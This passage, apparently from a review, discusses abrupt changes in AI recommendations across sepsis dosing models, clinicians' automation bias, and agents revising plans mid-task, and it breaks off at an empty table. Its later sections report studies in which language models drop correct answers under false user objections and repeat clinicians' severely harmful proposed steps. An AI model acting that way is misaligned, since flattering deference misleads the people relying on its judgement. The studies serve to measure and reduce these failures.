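A jump can also depend on developers' design choices. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained a neural-network model on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients, then changed one or two design choices at a time. The table shows how often each version recommended no vasopressor or the highest dose level, using one-hour steps.

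| | No vasopressor | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 84% | 4% |
| Original model | 40% | 16% |
| Different network for summarising the patient's history | 23% | 17% |
| Original model without past treatments | 0% | 13% |
| Different network, without past treatments | 1% | 60% |
| Original model, various random starts | 27–48% | 8–23% |

Lu and colleagues have an explanation for the effect of leaving out past treatments. Patients who have already had a lot of treatment tend to do worse, and their doctors are less likely to give them more. A model without this history makes heavy treatment look better than it is. Lu and colleagues found no comparable reason to prefer one summarising network over the other.

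Training begins from a set of arbitrary numbers called the random start. Changing these numbers altered how often the model recommended vasopressors, but the resulting policies had similar estimated values. The records therefore gave little basis for choosing between policies that treated patients quite differently.

These percentages cover all patients together, so they can hide disagreement about individuals. Two versions could recommend vasopressors equally often but for different people. To judge a particular jump, a developer should run several versions on that patient's data and see whether they recommend similar doses. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations where many versions agree, then asking experts to check those recommendations.

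Even versions of a model one training update apart can disagree about the best action. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured this in agents learning to play Atari video games (*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, 2022). A single update changed the action the agent rated highest in about 10 per cent of states. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed the highest-rated action in about 5 per cent of states after the agent had stopped improving, so many of the changes brought no benefit.

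Schaul and colleagues think churn requires noisy updates and a neural network in which each update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) likewise describes churn in states that were not in the data used for the update. Churn fell when the researchers used a training method that widens the gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions, which suggests that nearly equal scores are part of the cause. The actions were usually not interchangeable, so a switch between actions with close scores can still be a real change in what the agent does.

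Developers normally stop training a medical model before doctors use it, so churn could make its advice jump when they install a new version, but not from hour to hour. If a sepsis model behaved like the Atari agents, one additional training update could change the preferred dose in a tenth of patient states. The rate may be different in medical models. The AI Clinician used policy iteration, which showed hardly any churn on small test problems. Developers can check whether churn explains a jump by running the last few saved versions on the same patient. If half recommend 0.10 and half 0.50, the jump probably comes from nearly equal scores for the two doses.

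### Models that report their uncertainty

Some sepsis models estimate how uncertain their recommendations are. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues trained 25 networks on different random samples of the same patient records. They measured uncertainty by how much the networks' predicted outcomes differed from a common prediction. Uncertainty was higher for patients unlike most in the records, and it rose as patients approached death and fell as survivors approached discharge.

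They combine this uncertainty with the estimated value of each treatment and the probability that doctors would choose it:

score = β · value + (1 − β) · doctors' probability − λ · uncertainty

The values are rescaled to add up to 1 across the nine possible treatments. The user chooses β, the weight on the model's estimates relative to doctors' practice, and λ, the penalty for uncertainty. The table gives an invented example with two of the treatments.

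| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled value | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Doctors' probability | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Score with β = 1, λ = 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Score with β = 1, λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Score with β = 0.5, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The high dose scores better than the alternative on estimated value alone, about the same once uncertainty is included, and clearly worse once doctors' usual practice is included too. The score has no separate term for the patient's current dose, so it can still favour an abrupt change if doctors usually give similar patients a different dose.

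Nanayakkara and colleagues also found that the estimated values of different treatments were closer together in healthier patients than in sicker ones. Small errors in these estimates could therefore easily change which treatment ranked highest for a stable patient. By the model's estimates, such a patient would lose little by staying on the current dose for another hour.

Liu and colleagues show doctors a range of treatments instead of a single recommendation. They re-estimated the value of every treatment on 100 random resamples of the records, then marked each treatment as accepted, rejected (significantly lower in value than the best one) or unobserved (absent from the data for that state). The model rejected 69.9 per cent of the treatments doctors had given, with a stated confidence of 99 per cent.

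That confidence is too high, because the statistical test treats the 100 resamples as independent evidence. They all come from the same patients, so drawing more of them adds no information about the treatments, yet it makes even small differences statistically significant. With 100 resamples, the test would reject a treatment even if it beat the recommended one in three out of ten comparisons between resamples. Reporting how often each treatment comes out ahead would be more informative.

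### Advice that changes with the wording

Language models can change their medical advice when someone rewrites a patient's message without changing the medical facts. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, on messages about cancer and general health problems. The nine kinds of change included adding typos, extra spaces or exclamations, swapping the patient's gender, and making the tone more uncertain or more colourful.

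Language models can also give different answers to the same message, so the researchers measured how much more often the advice changed after a rewrite than after asking again with the same wording. For advice on whether patients could look after themselves at home, the increase ranged from 5.4 percentage points for text in capital letters to 12.9 for colourful language. Overall accuracy did not change in these messages, but the models more often wrongly advised patients to manage at home. A language model made some of the rewrites, including the colourful ones, and another extracted the advice from the answers, so those steps may have caused some of the measured changes.

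Newer models have the problem too. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in positive or negative terms, such as whether it works or does not work. The models reached the same conclusion 76.2 per cent of the time when asked the same positive question twice, and 72.0 per cent of the time when asked a positive and a negative question. Most of the disagreement therefore occurred even when the wording stayed the same. Framing had a larger effect in conversations of several turns, where answers agreed 78.4 per cent of the time under the same framing and 70.7 per cent under opposite framings.

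A rewrite can also change the medical meaning by accident. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) addresses this by comparing models with physicians. In cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewrite, their accuracy changed by only 0.8 percentage points on average, but the models' accuracy still fell substantially.

People are sensitive to presentation as well. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. The models were more sensitive than the students to changes in gender and style, but less sensitive to whether an AI system had turned the case into a conversation or a summary. In those rewritten cases, the students recommended fewer tests and more care at home. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a summary may leave out or play down details.

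Other people's opinions can strongly affect a model's advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases, each under 16 conditions. In some conditions, family or friends played down the symptoms. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), this shifted the advice towards less urgent care with an odds ratio of 11.7. That ratio would raise a 20 per cent chance of less urgent advice to about 75 per cent.

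Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test was unlike normal use because its exam format made the tool choose one of four letters and kept it from asking questions. Their objection mainly concerns how often the tool underestimated emergencies, but a tool that can ask about symptoms might also rely less on a relative's opinion.

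These results suggest two tests for an abrupt change in a language model's advice. The user can ask the same question several times to see how much the answer varies by chance, then rewrite the case in neutral words and ask again. If the change appears with only one wording, the patient's condition probably didn't cause it.

### When there is no jump to notice

A steady recommendation can also be wrong. In the Bayes example, 400 of the 1,000 unfamiliar cases produce no jump. A model that copies the previous dose will rarely jump, even when the patient urgently needs a change.

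Uncertainty estimates miss some of these cases. Nanayakkara and colleagues' networks consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave these drugs only about 40 per cent of the time and much less often in the last ten hours. The result was similar when the researchers required a set share of the networks to agree. They think the gap arose partly because families and doctors had decided to stop life-prolonging treatment, and the training data did not record those decisions. All 25 networks lacked this information, so agreement between them could not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that resampling can't detect a bias in the records.

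Counting similar cases can also fail. Liu and colleagues point out that a model with discrete states puts even a very unusual patient into the nearest group. That group may contain hundreds of cases, none much like this patient. The developer should therefore also measure how far the patient is from the rest of the group. The guardian that Yan and colleagues introduced in 2025 does something similar during training by flagging combinations of patient and treatment that are rare in the records.

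Smoothing makes bad recommendations harder to notice. Suppose the model recommends raising norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.50, but a rate limit allows only 0.10 per step. The doctor sees a recommendation of 0.20, which looks like an ordinary adjustment. If a faulty reading caused the jump, the limit has reduced the immediate harm but also hidden the jump that could have alerted the doctor, and the next recommendation may be 0.30. Averaging several models can have the same effect. If half recommend 0.10 and half 0.50, the average is 0.30, a dose that none of them recommended.

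The system should log the raw recommendation alongside the one it displays. The log should also include the inputs, the scores of the leading options, the number of similar cases and the model version, so that someone can investigate the cause later. If the gap between the raw and displayed doses is large, the doctor should see it straight away.

### Choosing a response

When a recommendation is abrupt, these checks can run in order:

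1. **Inputs.** Repeat doubtful measurements and confirm the current treatment. If something was wrong, correct it and run the model again.
2. **The patient.** Decide whether the patient's condition has changed enough to explain the jump.
3. **The records.** Check how closely recorded patients resemble this one, and how many of them received the recommended treatment.
4. **Stability.** Vary the readings within their measurement error and compare several versions of the model. For a language model, repeat the question and reword it.

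The results point to one of four responses.

| Response | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Make the full change | The patient has changed, many similar patients received the treatment, and the recommendation is stable |
| Take a smaller step | The versions agree on the direction but not the size, the dose in between is safe, and its effect will show before the next decision |
| Gather more data | Another test could change the choice, and the patient can safely wait for it |
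| Refer to a person | The case is unfamiliar, few similar patients received the treatment, or the checks conflict |

If two options have nearly equal scores and the case is otherwise familiar, staying on the current course is reasonable, because the model's estimated gain from switching is small and switching may have drawbacks of its own. A smaller step isn't always a safe compromise. Half a dose can be too little for a patient in severe shock, and a choice between two drugs may have no intermediate option.

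Urgency can change the order of checking and taking over. If a patient's blood pressure has collapsed, a doctor should take over immediately and run the checks while treating the patient. Referral also depends on whether the person can recognise unsafe advice, and they may not be able to.

Checking the patient's condition early reduces the number of referrals. In the Bayes example, reviewing every jump would take 1,050 reviews per 10,000 recommendations and find 600 unfamiliar cases. Reviewing only the jumps in steady patients would take 620 reviews and find 530 of those cases. Neither approach would find the 400 unfamiliar cases without a jump. Randomly reviewing the recommendations without a jump would find about one of these cases in every 22 reviews, so it is more practical to have software check every recommendation for similarity to the records.

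## Whether doctors catch unsafe recommendations

Many designs for AI advice assume that a doctor will stop a dangerous change. Two experiments with intensive care doctors tested parts of this assumption for doses of sepsis treatments. In the first, doctors stopped most of the extreme doses, but unsafe advice still shifted what they prescribed. Clinicians have done worse in other experiments, where the errors were less obvious.

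### A simulated intensive care ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour (228 trials in total). A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the doctor could revise both doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

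The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which called for far too much or too little of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. In a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 per cent of the safe and unsafe labels.

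| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average change in fluid (millilitres per hour) | 80 | 40 |

Doctors would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through. The paper's summary gives a higher rejection rate, 92 per cent, because it also counts doctors who asked for a second opinion. But no senior colleague gave one, so the experiment can't show what a senior view would have changed. Many doctors also wanted help whatever the advice was, and in 40 per cent of trials they wanted it before seeing any. The summary compares the 92 per cent with 29 per cent for safe advice, but the lower figure excludes requests for a second opinion. Including them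 would raise it to at least 36 per cent.

The rate may be lower than 83 per cent in ordinary use. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe and the same rates held, doctors would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one, and might become less careful.

A doctor who rejects safe advice isn't always making a mistake, since several doses may be reasonable, but good advice can be lost this way. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses two studies of clinicians who judged the same cases with and without AI. In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. In some settings, the difference between clinicians with AI and the model alone was small enough to be due to chance.

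### What explanations and a nurse changed

The screen also showed four explanations for each recommendation: how much better the model rated it than the alternatives, its predicted effect on mortality, the five most important patient features, and the three most influential training cases. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI screen about 37 per cent more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look at the explanations significantly more often. They also did not look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin more often to find out what was wrong.

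This is weak evidence against explanations in general. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not have caught the error by reading them more closely. The experiment also had no group without explanations, and 19 doctors were too few to detect a modest difference in attention.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of stopping the recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe dose through. A senior doctor might be more persuasive than a nurse, whether arguing for or against the recommendation, but Festor and colleagues did not test this.

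### Unsafe advice can still move the dose

Doctors changed at least one dose in 46 per cent of trials after seeing the recommendation. To measure how far they followed it, the researchers calculated

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

Influence measures how far a doctor moves from their first dose toward the AI's, from 0 if they ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it fully. It did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. If influence also stays the same however far the AI's dose is from the doctor's, a more distant recommendation will change the prescription more. With an influence of 0.2, a doctor who first chose 0.10 micrograms of norepinephrine would move to 0.11 if the AI recommended 0.15, but to 0.18 if it recommended 0.50.

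The published averages for norepinephrine roughly fit this pattern. Among the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data, final doses were on average 0.04 from the safe recommendation and 0.30 from the unsafe one. Adding the average changes in the table gives starting distances of about 0.05 and 0.38, so doctors closed about a fifth of the gap in both cases. This is only a rough check, because it combines final distances for 19 doctors with average changes for all 38 and assumes that every change was towards the advice. A few doctors who made large changes could also account for much of the average change.

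Doctors changed their fluid doses less after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence because it was further from doctors' usual practice. That doesn't fit the fluid figures well, since the 19 doctors' final doses were about as far from the unsafe recommendations as from the safe ones (155 and 171 millilitres per hour).

### Doses from the AI Clinician itself

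An earlier experiment, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), used real recommendations from the AI Clinician. The researchers showed 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each on a computer, the first four for practice. The cases came from 24 patients, and for some of them the AI recommended very different doses from those their own doctors had given.

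Doctors saw some cases with no advice and others with one of three kinds of additional information. The table shows how much doctors' doses with this information differed from those of doctors who saw the same patients without it.

| Additional information | Fluid (millilitres per hour) | Norepinephrine (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses other doctors had given similar patients | 70 | 0.04 |
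| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant for the AI's doses, with or without an explanation, but not for other doctors' doses. These figures measure the size of each difference but not its direction, so random differences add up instead of cancelling out. Since a shift of 70 was not significant, much of the shift of 90 may be ordinary variation between doctors.

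The explanation listed the five features that best matched the patient to the AI Clinician's group of similar patients. It did not increase the effect of the advice, and some doctors said the listed features made no physiological sense. Doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the advice. The experiment tested only basic explanations, and it can't show whether the advice improved treatment because the cases had no known best dose.

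### What this says about large changes

Neither experiment varied the size of the recommended change independently of its safety. Festor and colleagues did measure how far each doctor's first dose was from the average doctor's. Doctors who missed more unsafe recommendations tended to be further from the average, but the correlation was not significant. This comparison tests whether unusual prescribers are easier to mislead, not whether doctors notice a large recommended change.

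Doctors' own first doses varied widely, differing from the average for the same patient by a mean of 217 millilitres of fluid per hour and 0.04 micrograms of norepinephrine. If the AI recommends 0.30 micrograms of norepinephrine, that is a large change for a doctor who planned to give 0.05 but a small one for a doctor who planned to give 0.25. Both planned doses may also be far from the dose the patient is receiving now.

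The 2023 experiment did not record a first dose before showing the advice, so it can't show how far any one doctor moved. Doctors' doses became more varied when the recommendation was above the usual dose and less varied when it was below. An average shift can therefore mean that some doctors follow a large increase while others ignore it.

A better test would show doctors four kinds of recommendation for the same patient: small and safe, large and safe, small and unsafe, and large and unsafe. A large safe change might be a rapid increase in vasopressor dose when the patient's blood pressure has collapsed, and a small unsafe one might keep the drug running when blood pressure is already too high. If doctors reject both large changes, they are reacting to size instead of danger. The test should also follow each patient over several decisions. In the simulated ward, doctors made one decision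 per patient, so the experiment can't show whether they would notice a harmful increase spread over several ordinary-looking steps.

### When errors are harder to see

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

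Even experienced radiologists can accept plausible errors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. A wrong category on a mammogram is probably harder to spot than an extreme dose, which may explain much of the difference between these results and those from the simulated ward.

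Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult answers without the errors.

Results were less discouraging when physicians could adjust the advice. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a treatment that experts rated best in 56.3 per cent of decisions. They improved on poor advice, since always following the recommendation would have produced such a choice in only 31.8 per cent. Physicians without advice made such a choice in 47.1 per cent of decisions, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the advice helped.

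One response is to hide doubtful advice and leave the decision to the clinician. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians who treated hospital patients for acute breathing failure (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025). The table covers decisions where the AI was wrong, or where the system for hiding doubtful advice treated it as wrong.

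| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | Prediction hidden, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the prediction prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the notice as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although the researchers had told them it was not. Referring a decision to a person can therefore affect what that person decides. A real system would also be worse at choosing which predictions to hide, because this one used the known diagnoses to find the AI's errors.

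### Recording the doctor's decision first

A doctor who records a dose before seeing the AI's has to form an independent view, and the record later shows how far the advice moved the decision. But recording a dose first doesn't prevent harm from wrong advice. Doctors in the simulated ward recorded their first doses and still changed them after unsafe advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before seeing the AI's feedback, and wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so recording may have reduced the harm without removing it.

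Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians do better seeing an AI's answer before or after giving their own. In their randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's answer first was better by 8.9 percentage points. The researchers did not plant unsafe advice, and the AI alone scored 87 per cent, so the trial favoured physicians who relied on the AI. It doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

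The trial also revealed a problem with showing a language model the doctor's answer. Although the model had instructions to analyse the case independently, its analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this effect in 21 configurations of eight models. When a simulated doctor's list of diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. They also repeated 41 per cent of the doctor's proposed next steps that experts had rated severely harmful. A system that records the doctor's decision first should therefore keep it from the model until the model has answered. This precaution matters less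 for a dosing model like the AI Clinician, which does not receive the doctor's plan.

### Showing the size of the change

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes three safeguards: an independent first assessment, practice with deliberately wrong AI advice, and a pause when the advice conflicts with findings at the bedside. It does not test them in combination.

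None of these experiments tested showing doctors how large the proposed change is. A screen could display the patient's current dose, the doctor's planned dose and the AI's dose together. If these were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50 micrograms and doctors usually adjusted the drug by 0.05, the screen would show that the AI's change was eight times the usual step. It could also show automatic warning signs, such as a low number of similar patients.

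The display might help a doctor notice a large change in dose that is easy to miss when only the new number is shown, but it could also discourage a large change that the patient needs. It would give no warning when the dangerous advice is to leave a dose unchanged. In an emergency, entering a planned dose first could delay treatment, so doctors would need a way to skip that step.

A trial could have all doctors record a first dose, then randomly assign them to see the display or not. Suppose doctors without the display let 17 per cent of unsafe recommendations through, as in the simulated ward. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate, the trial would need about 240 unsafe cases in each group, or 120 doctors per group with two unsafe cases each. It would need somewhat more doctors if the same ones tended to miss both cases.

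## AI agents that reconsider a plan partway through a task

A language model working as an *agent* carries out tasks itself, such as editing files, running commands or booking travel. Partway through a task, new information may show that the plan has failed or that a better one exists. A small change isn't always possible at that point. A norepinephrine dose halfway between 0.10 and 0.50 micrograms still works, but stopping a task halfway can leave things worse than finishing it or never starting it. Other people may also have made arrangements that depend on the plan.

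### A database migration stopped halfway

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its records from an old database to a new one. The move takes ten hours, and the shop loses $1,000 each hour it is closed. Over the following year, the new database will be worth $15,000 more to the shop than the old one. After six hours, the agent discovers a better design, worth $20,000 more than the old database, which would also take ten hours to install. Undoing work takes half as long as doing it. The table shows what the shop gains or loses from that moment on.

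| Option after six hours | Hours still closed | If the new database works | If it loses payment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the move | 4 | $11,000 | −$19,000 |
| Go back to the old database | 3 | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Go back, then install the better design | 13 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Stop and leave it half done | No limit | −$1,000 an hour | −$1,000 an hour |

Before the move began, the better design would have been the right choice, with a net gain of $10,000 against $5,000. After six hours, finishing is better by $4,000 because only four hours of work remain. The six hours already lost don't affect this comparison, because no option recovers them. After h hours, finishing is worth 5 + h thousand dollars and changing to the better design is worth 10 − h/2 thousand, so finishing is better after 3 hours 20 minutes. The cost of changing course grows as the task proceeds, unlike a fixed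 switching cost.

The last column covers the case in which the agent also finds that a fault in the new database will lose payment records and leave the shop $15,000 worse off over the year than the old database would. Finishing the move is then worse than going back, even in the last hour.

These figures assume that the agent can undo its work, which it can't do if it deletes the old records as it goes. *Revisable by Design*, a 2026 paper on users who change a task while an agent is working on it, treats the reversibility of actions as the main constraint. An agent should therefore look hardest for problems just before a step it can't undo. The order of the steps matters too. If the agent copied all the records first, kept the shop running on the old database and switched over only at the end, stopping halfway would do little harm.

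### Repairing a plan or planning afresh

Researchers in automated planning distinguish *plan repair*, which changes the broken parts of a plan and keeps the rest, from *replanning*, which starts again from the current situation. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared the two in *Plan stability* (2006). They measured stability as the distance between the old and new plans, counting the actions that appear in only one of them, so replacing one action gives a distance of 2. They valued stability because people and other agents who work with a planner rely on its plans being predictable.

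*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) summarises results in which repair produced new plans faster than replanning did, and with fewer changes. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives figures for one of the benchmarks used, where repair changed 8.9 per cent of the actions in the original plan's first step and replanning changed 66.0 per cent. The advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem. But Tewari also cites an earlier proof by Nebel and Koehler that, in the worst case, reusing a plan takes as much computation as making a new one, and that changing as little as possible can take more.

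A recent comparison used trips that had lost a flight, a hotel or an attraction. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested three methods:

- **Replanning:** a language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a constraint solver builds a complete new itinerary.
- **Repair:** a program without a language model divides the trip into tasks and subtasks, replaces the part that failed, and widens the repair if that doesn't work.
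- **Local editing:** a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items.

The table covers the 375 solvable cases with one disruption and 200 cases with two or three disruptions at once. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the language model for replanning and local editing.

| | Replanning | Repair | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disruption: valid new itinerary | 96.0% | 95.7% | 83.7% |
| Changes to the itinerary | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
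| Original bookings and plans kept | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Several disruptions: valid new itinerary | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Changes to the itinerary | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Original bookings and plans kept | 57% | 87% | 86% |

With several disruptions, replanning solved 186 of the 200 cases and repair solved 178, a difference that could be due to chance. There were 167 cases that both solved and only three that neither solved. An agent that tried repair first and replanned only when repair failed would have solved 197, provided it could recognise a failed repair. It would also have kept most of the original itinerary in the 178 cases that repair solved. However, it could have waited a long time before replanning, because 12 of the repair program's 22 failures came from reaching its 300-second limit.

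The methods differed in more than how much of the plan they reconsidered. For example, the replanning method included no preference for keeping existing bookings, so a version with one might have changed fewer of them.

### A price for changing the plan

Tewari turns the choice into a calculation. Let V be the value of the best plan still available after something goes wrong. The two options are then worth

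repair: V − Δ − c_R − σD_R

replanning: V − c_P − σD_P

Here Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best one, c_R and c_P are the amounts of computation needed to repair and to replan, and D_R and D_P are the distances of the resulting plans from the old one. The *stability price*, σ, is how much each changed action disrupts the people and systems that rely on the plan. Repair is better when the damage is shallow or σ is high enough, and replanning is better otherwise. If giving up or handing the task to a person is worth more than either, the agent should do that instead.

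In Yuan and colleagues' averages for one disruption, replanning makes 5.6 more changes than repair. Suppose computing is free and, before counting those changes, a new itinerary is worth $50 more to the traveller than a repaired one. Repair is then the better choice if each additional change costs the traveller more than about $9.

How much of a plan a failure affects depends on how the plan's actions are linked. If each of ten actions needs the one before it, a failure at a random point affects 5.5 actions on average, including the one that failed. If the same ten actions form five separate pairs, the average is 1.5. An agent that divides a task into independent parts can therefore keep more of its plan when an action fails.

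Tewari concludes that if planning uses no resources, the only reason to keep a worse plan is that others depend on it. The basic model assumes that replanning finds the best plan. But a language model may only estimate that its new plan is better, and the optimizer's curse tends to inflate that estimate. An agent therefore has some reason to distrust a small predicted gain even when nobody else relies on the old plan.

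In Tewari's model, when disruptions keep coming, the best policy can be to continue with a plan the agent would never choose from scratch, because each revision carries a penalty. Repairs also build up "patch debt", which makes later changes harder, until rebuilding becomes worthwhile. Tewari checked these results numerically but did not test them on working agents.

### Holding on to early assumptions

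Language models often fail to revise an early mistake when new information arrives. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. All 15 models did worse, by an average of 39 per cent, than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept 95.1 per cent of their performance on the original instructions, so the splitting itself did little harm.

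The models lost some ability, but mostly they became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores, which more than doubled to about 50 points out of 100. Models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and then build on their own wrong answers.

Repeating the user's information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1 when they came one at a time. Adding a final message that restated every piece raised the score from 59.1 to 76.6. The model then had the same information as in the single message, so the remaining gap of 14 points probably comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts. When a conversation has gone wrong, starting a new one with all the requirements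 may work better than another correction.

The models in that experiment are old, but *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models still have the problem. Training smaller models to answer a gradually revealed task as they would answer the complete instruction restored 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a misunderstanding of what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can misjudge what the user wants at the start and then keep to its guess.

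*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes agents that settle on one interpretation early in a long task and follow it to the end. Nothing crashes, and the work can look coherent even if the interpretation is wrong. In a simulated business from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-397B made an optimistic plan in month 0 without checking the company's own records. It ran forecasts that reinforced the plan through month 24 and put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. GPT-5.4 explored the company's situation at the start and never revisited its analysis. These cases don't show how common such failures are.

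People also persist with goals for too long, partly because of the effort they have already put in. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated an experiment on this *sunk cost fallacy* with language models. Most models differed from people, and from one another, in how strongly they held on to a goal, so a developer has to measure persistence for each model.

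### A bias towards inaction

*Omission bias* is a preference for inaction over action, even when inaction does as much harm or more. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias than people, and a second study with 490 participants replicated the result. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing the question could change their decision even when the physical action was the same.

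The effect of this bias on a half-finished task is hard to predict, because inaction could mean either stopping work or letting a running process continue. The tendency to answer "no" could have a more direct effect. If it carries over from moral dilemmas, a model might answer "no" both to "Should I finish the migration?" and to "Should I undo it?", and leave the shop closed. A developer can reduce this risk by asking the model to compare named options, including leaving things as they are.

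### Giving way under pressure

Models also abandon correct answers when a user objects. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models working as agents changed their initial judgements. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of them. When users made false counterclaims, 13 to 27.5 per cent of initially correct judgements became wrong, depending on the model.

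A model that never changes its answer can't correct its mistakes, so Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both whether models abandoned correct answers and whether they corrected wrong ones. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and a user then said the answer seemed wrong without giving a reason. The models could write a reply of limited length before giving a final answer.

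| Model and questions | Longest reply (tokens) | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
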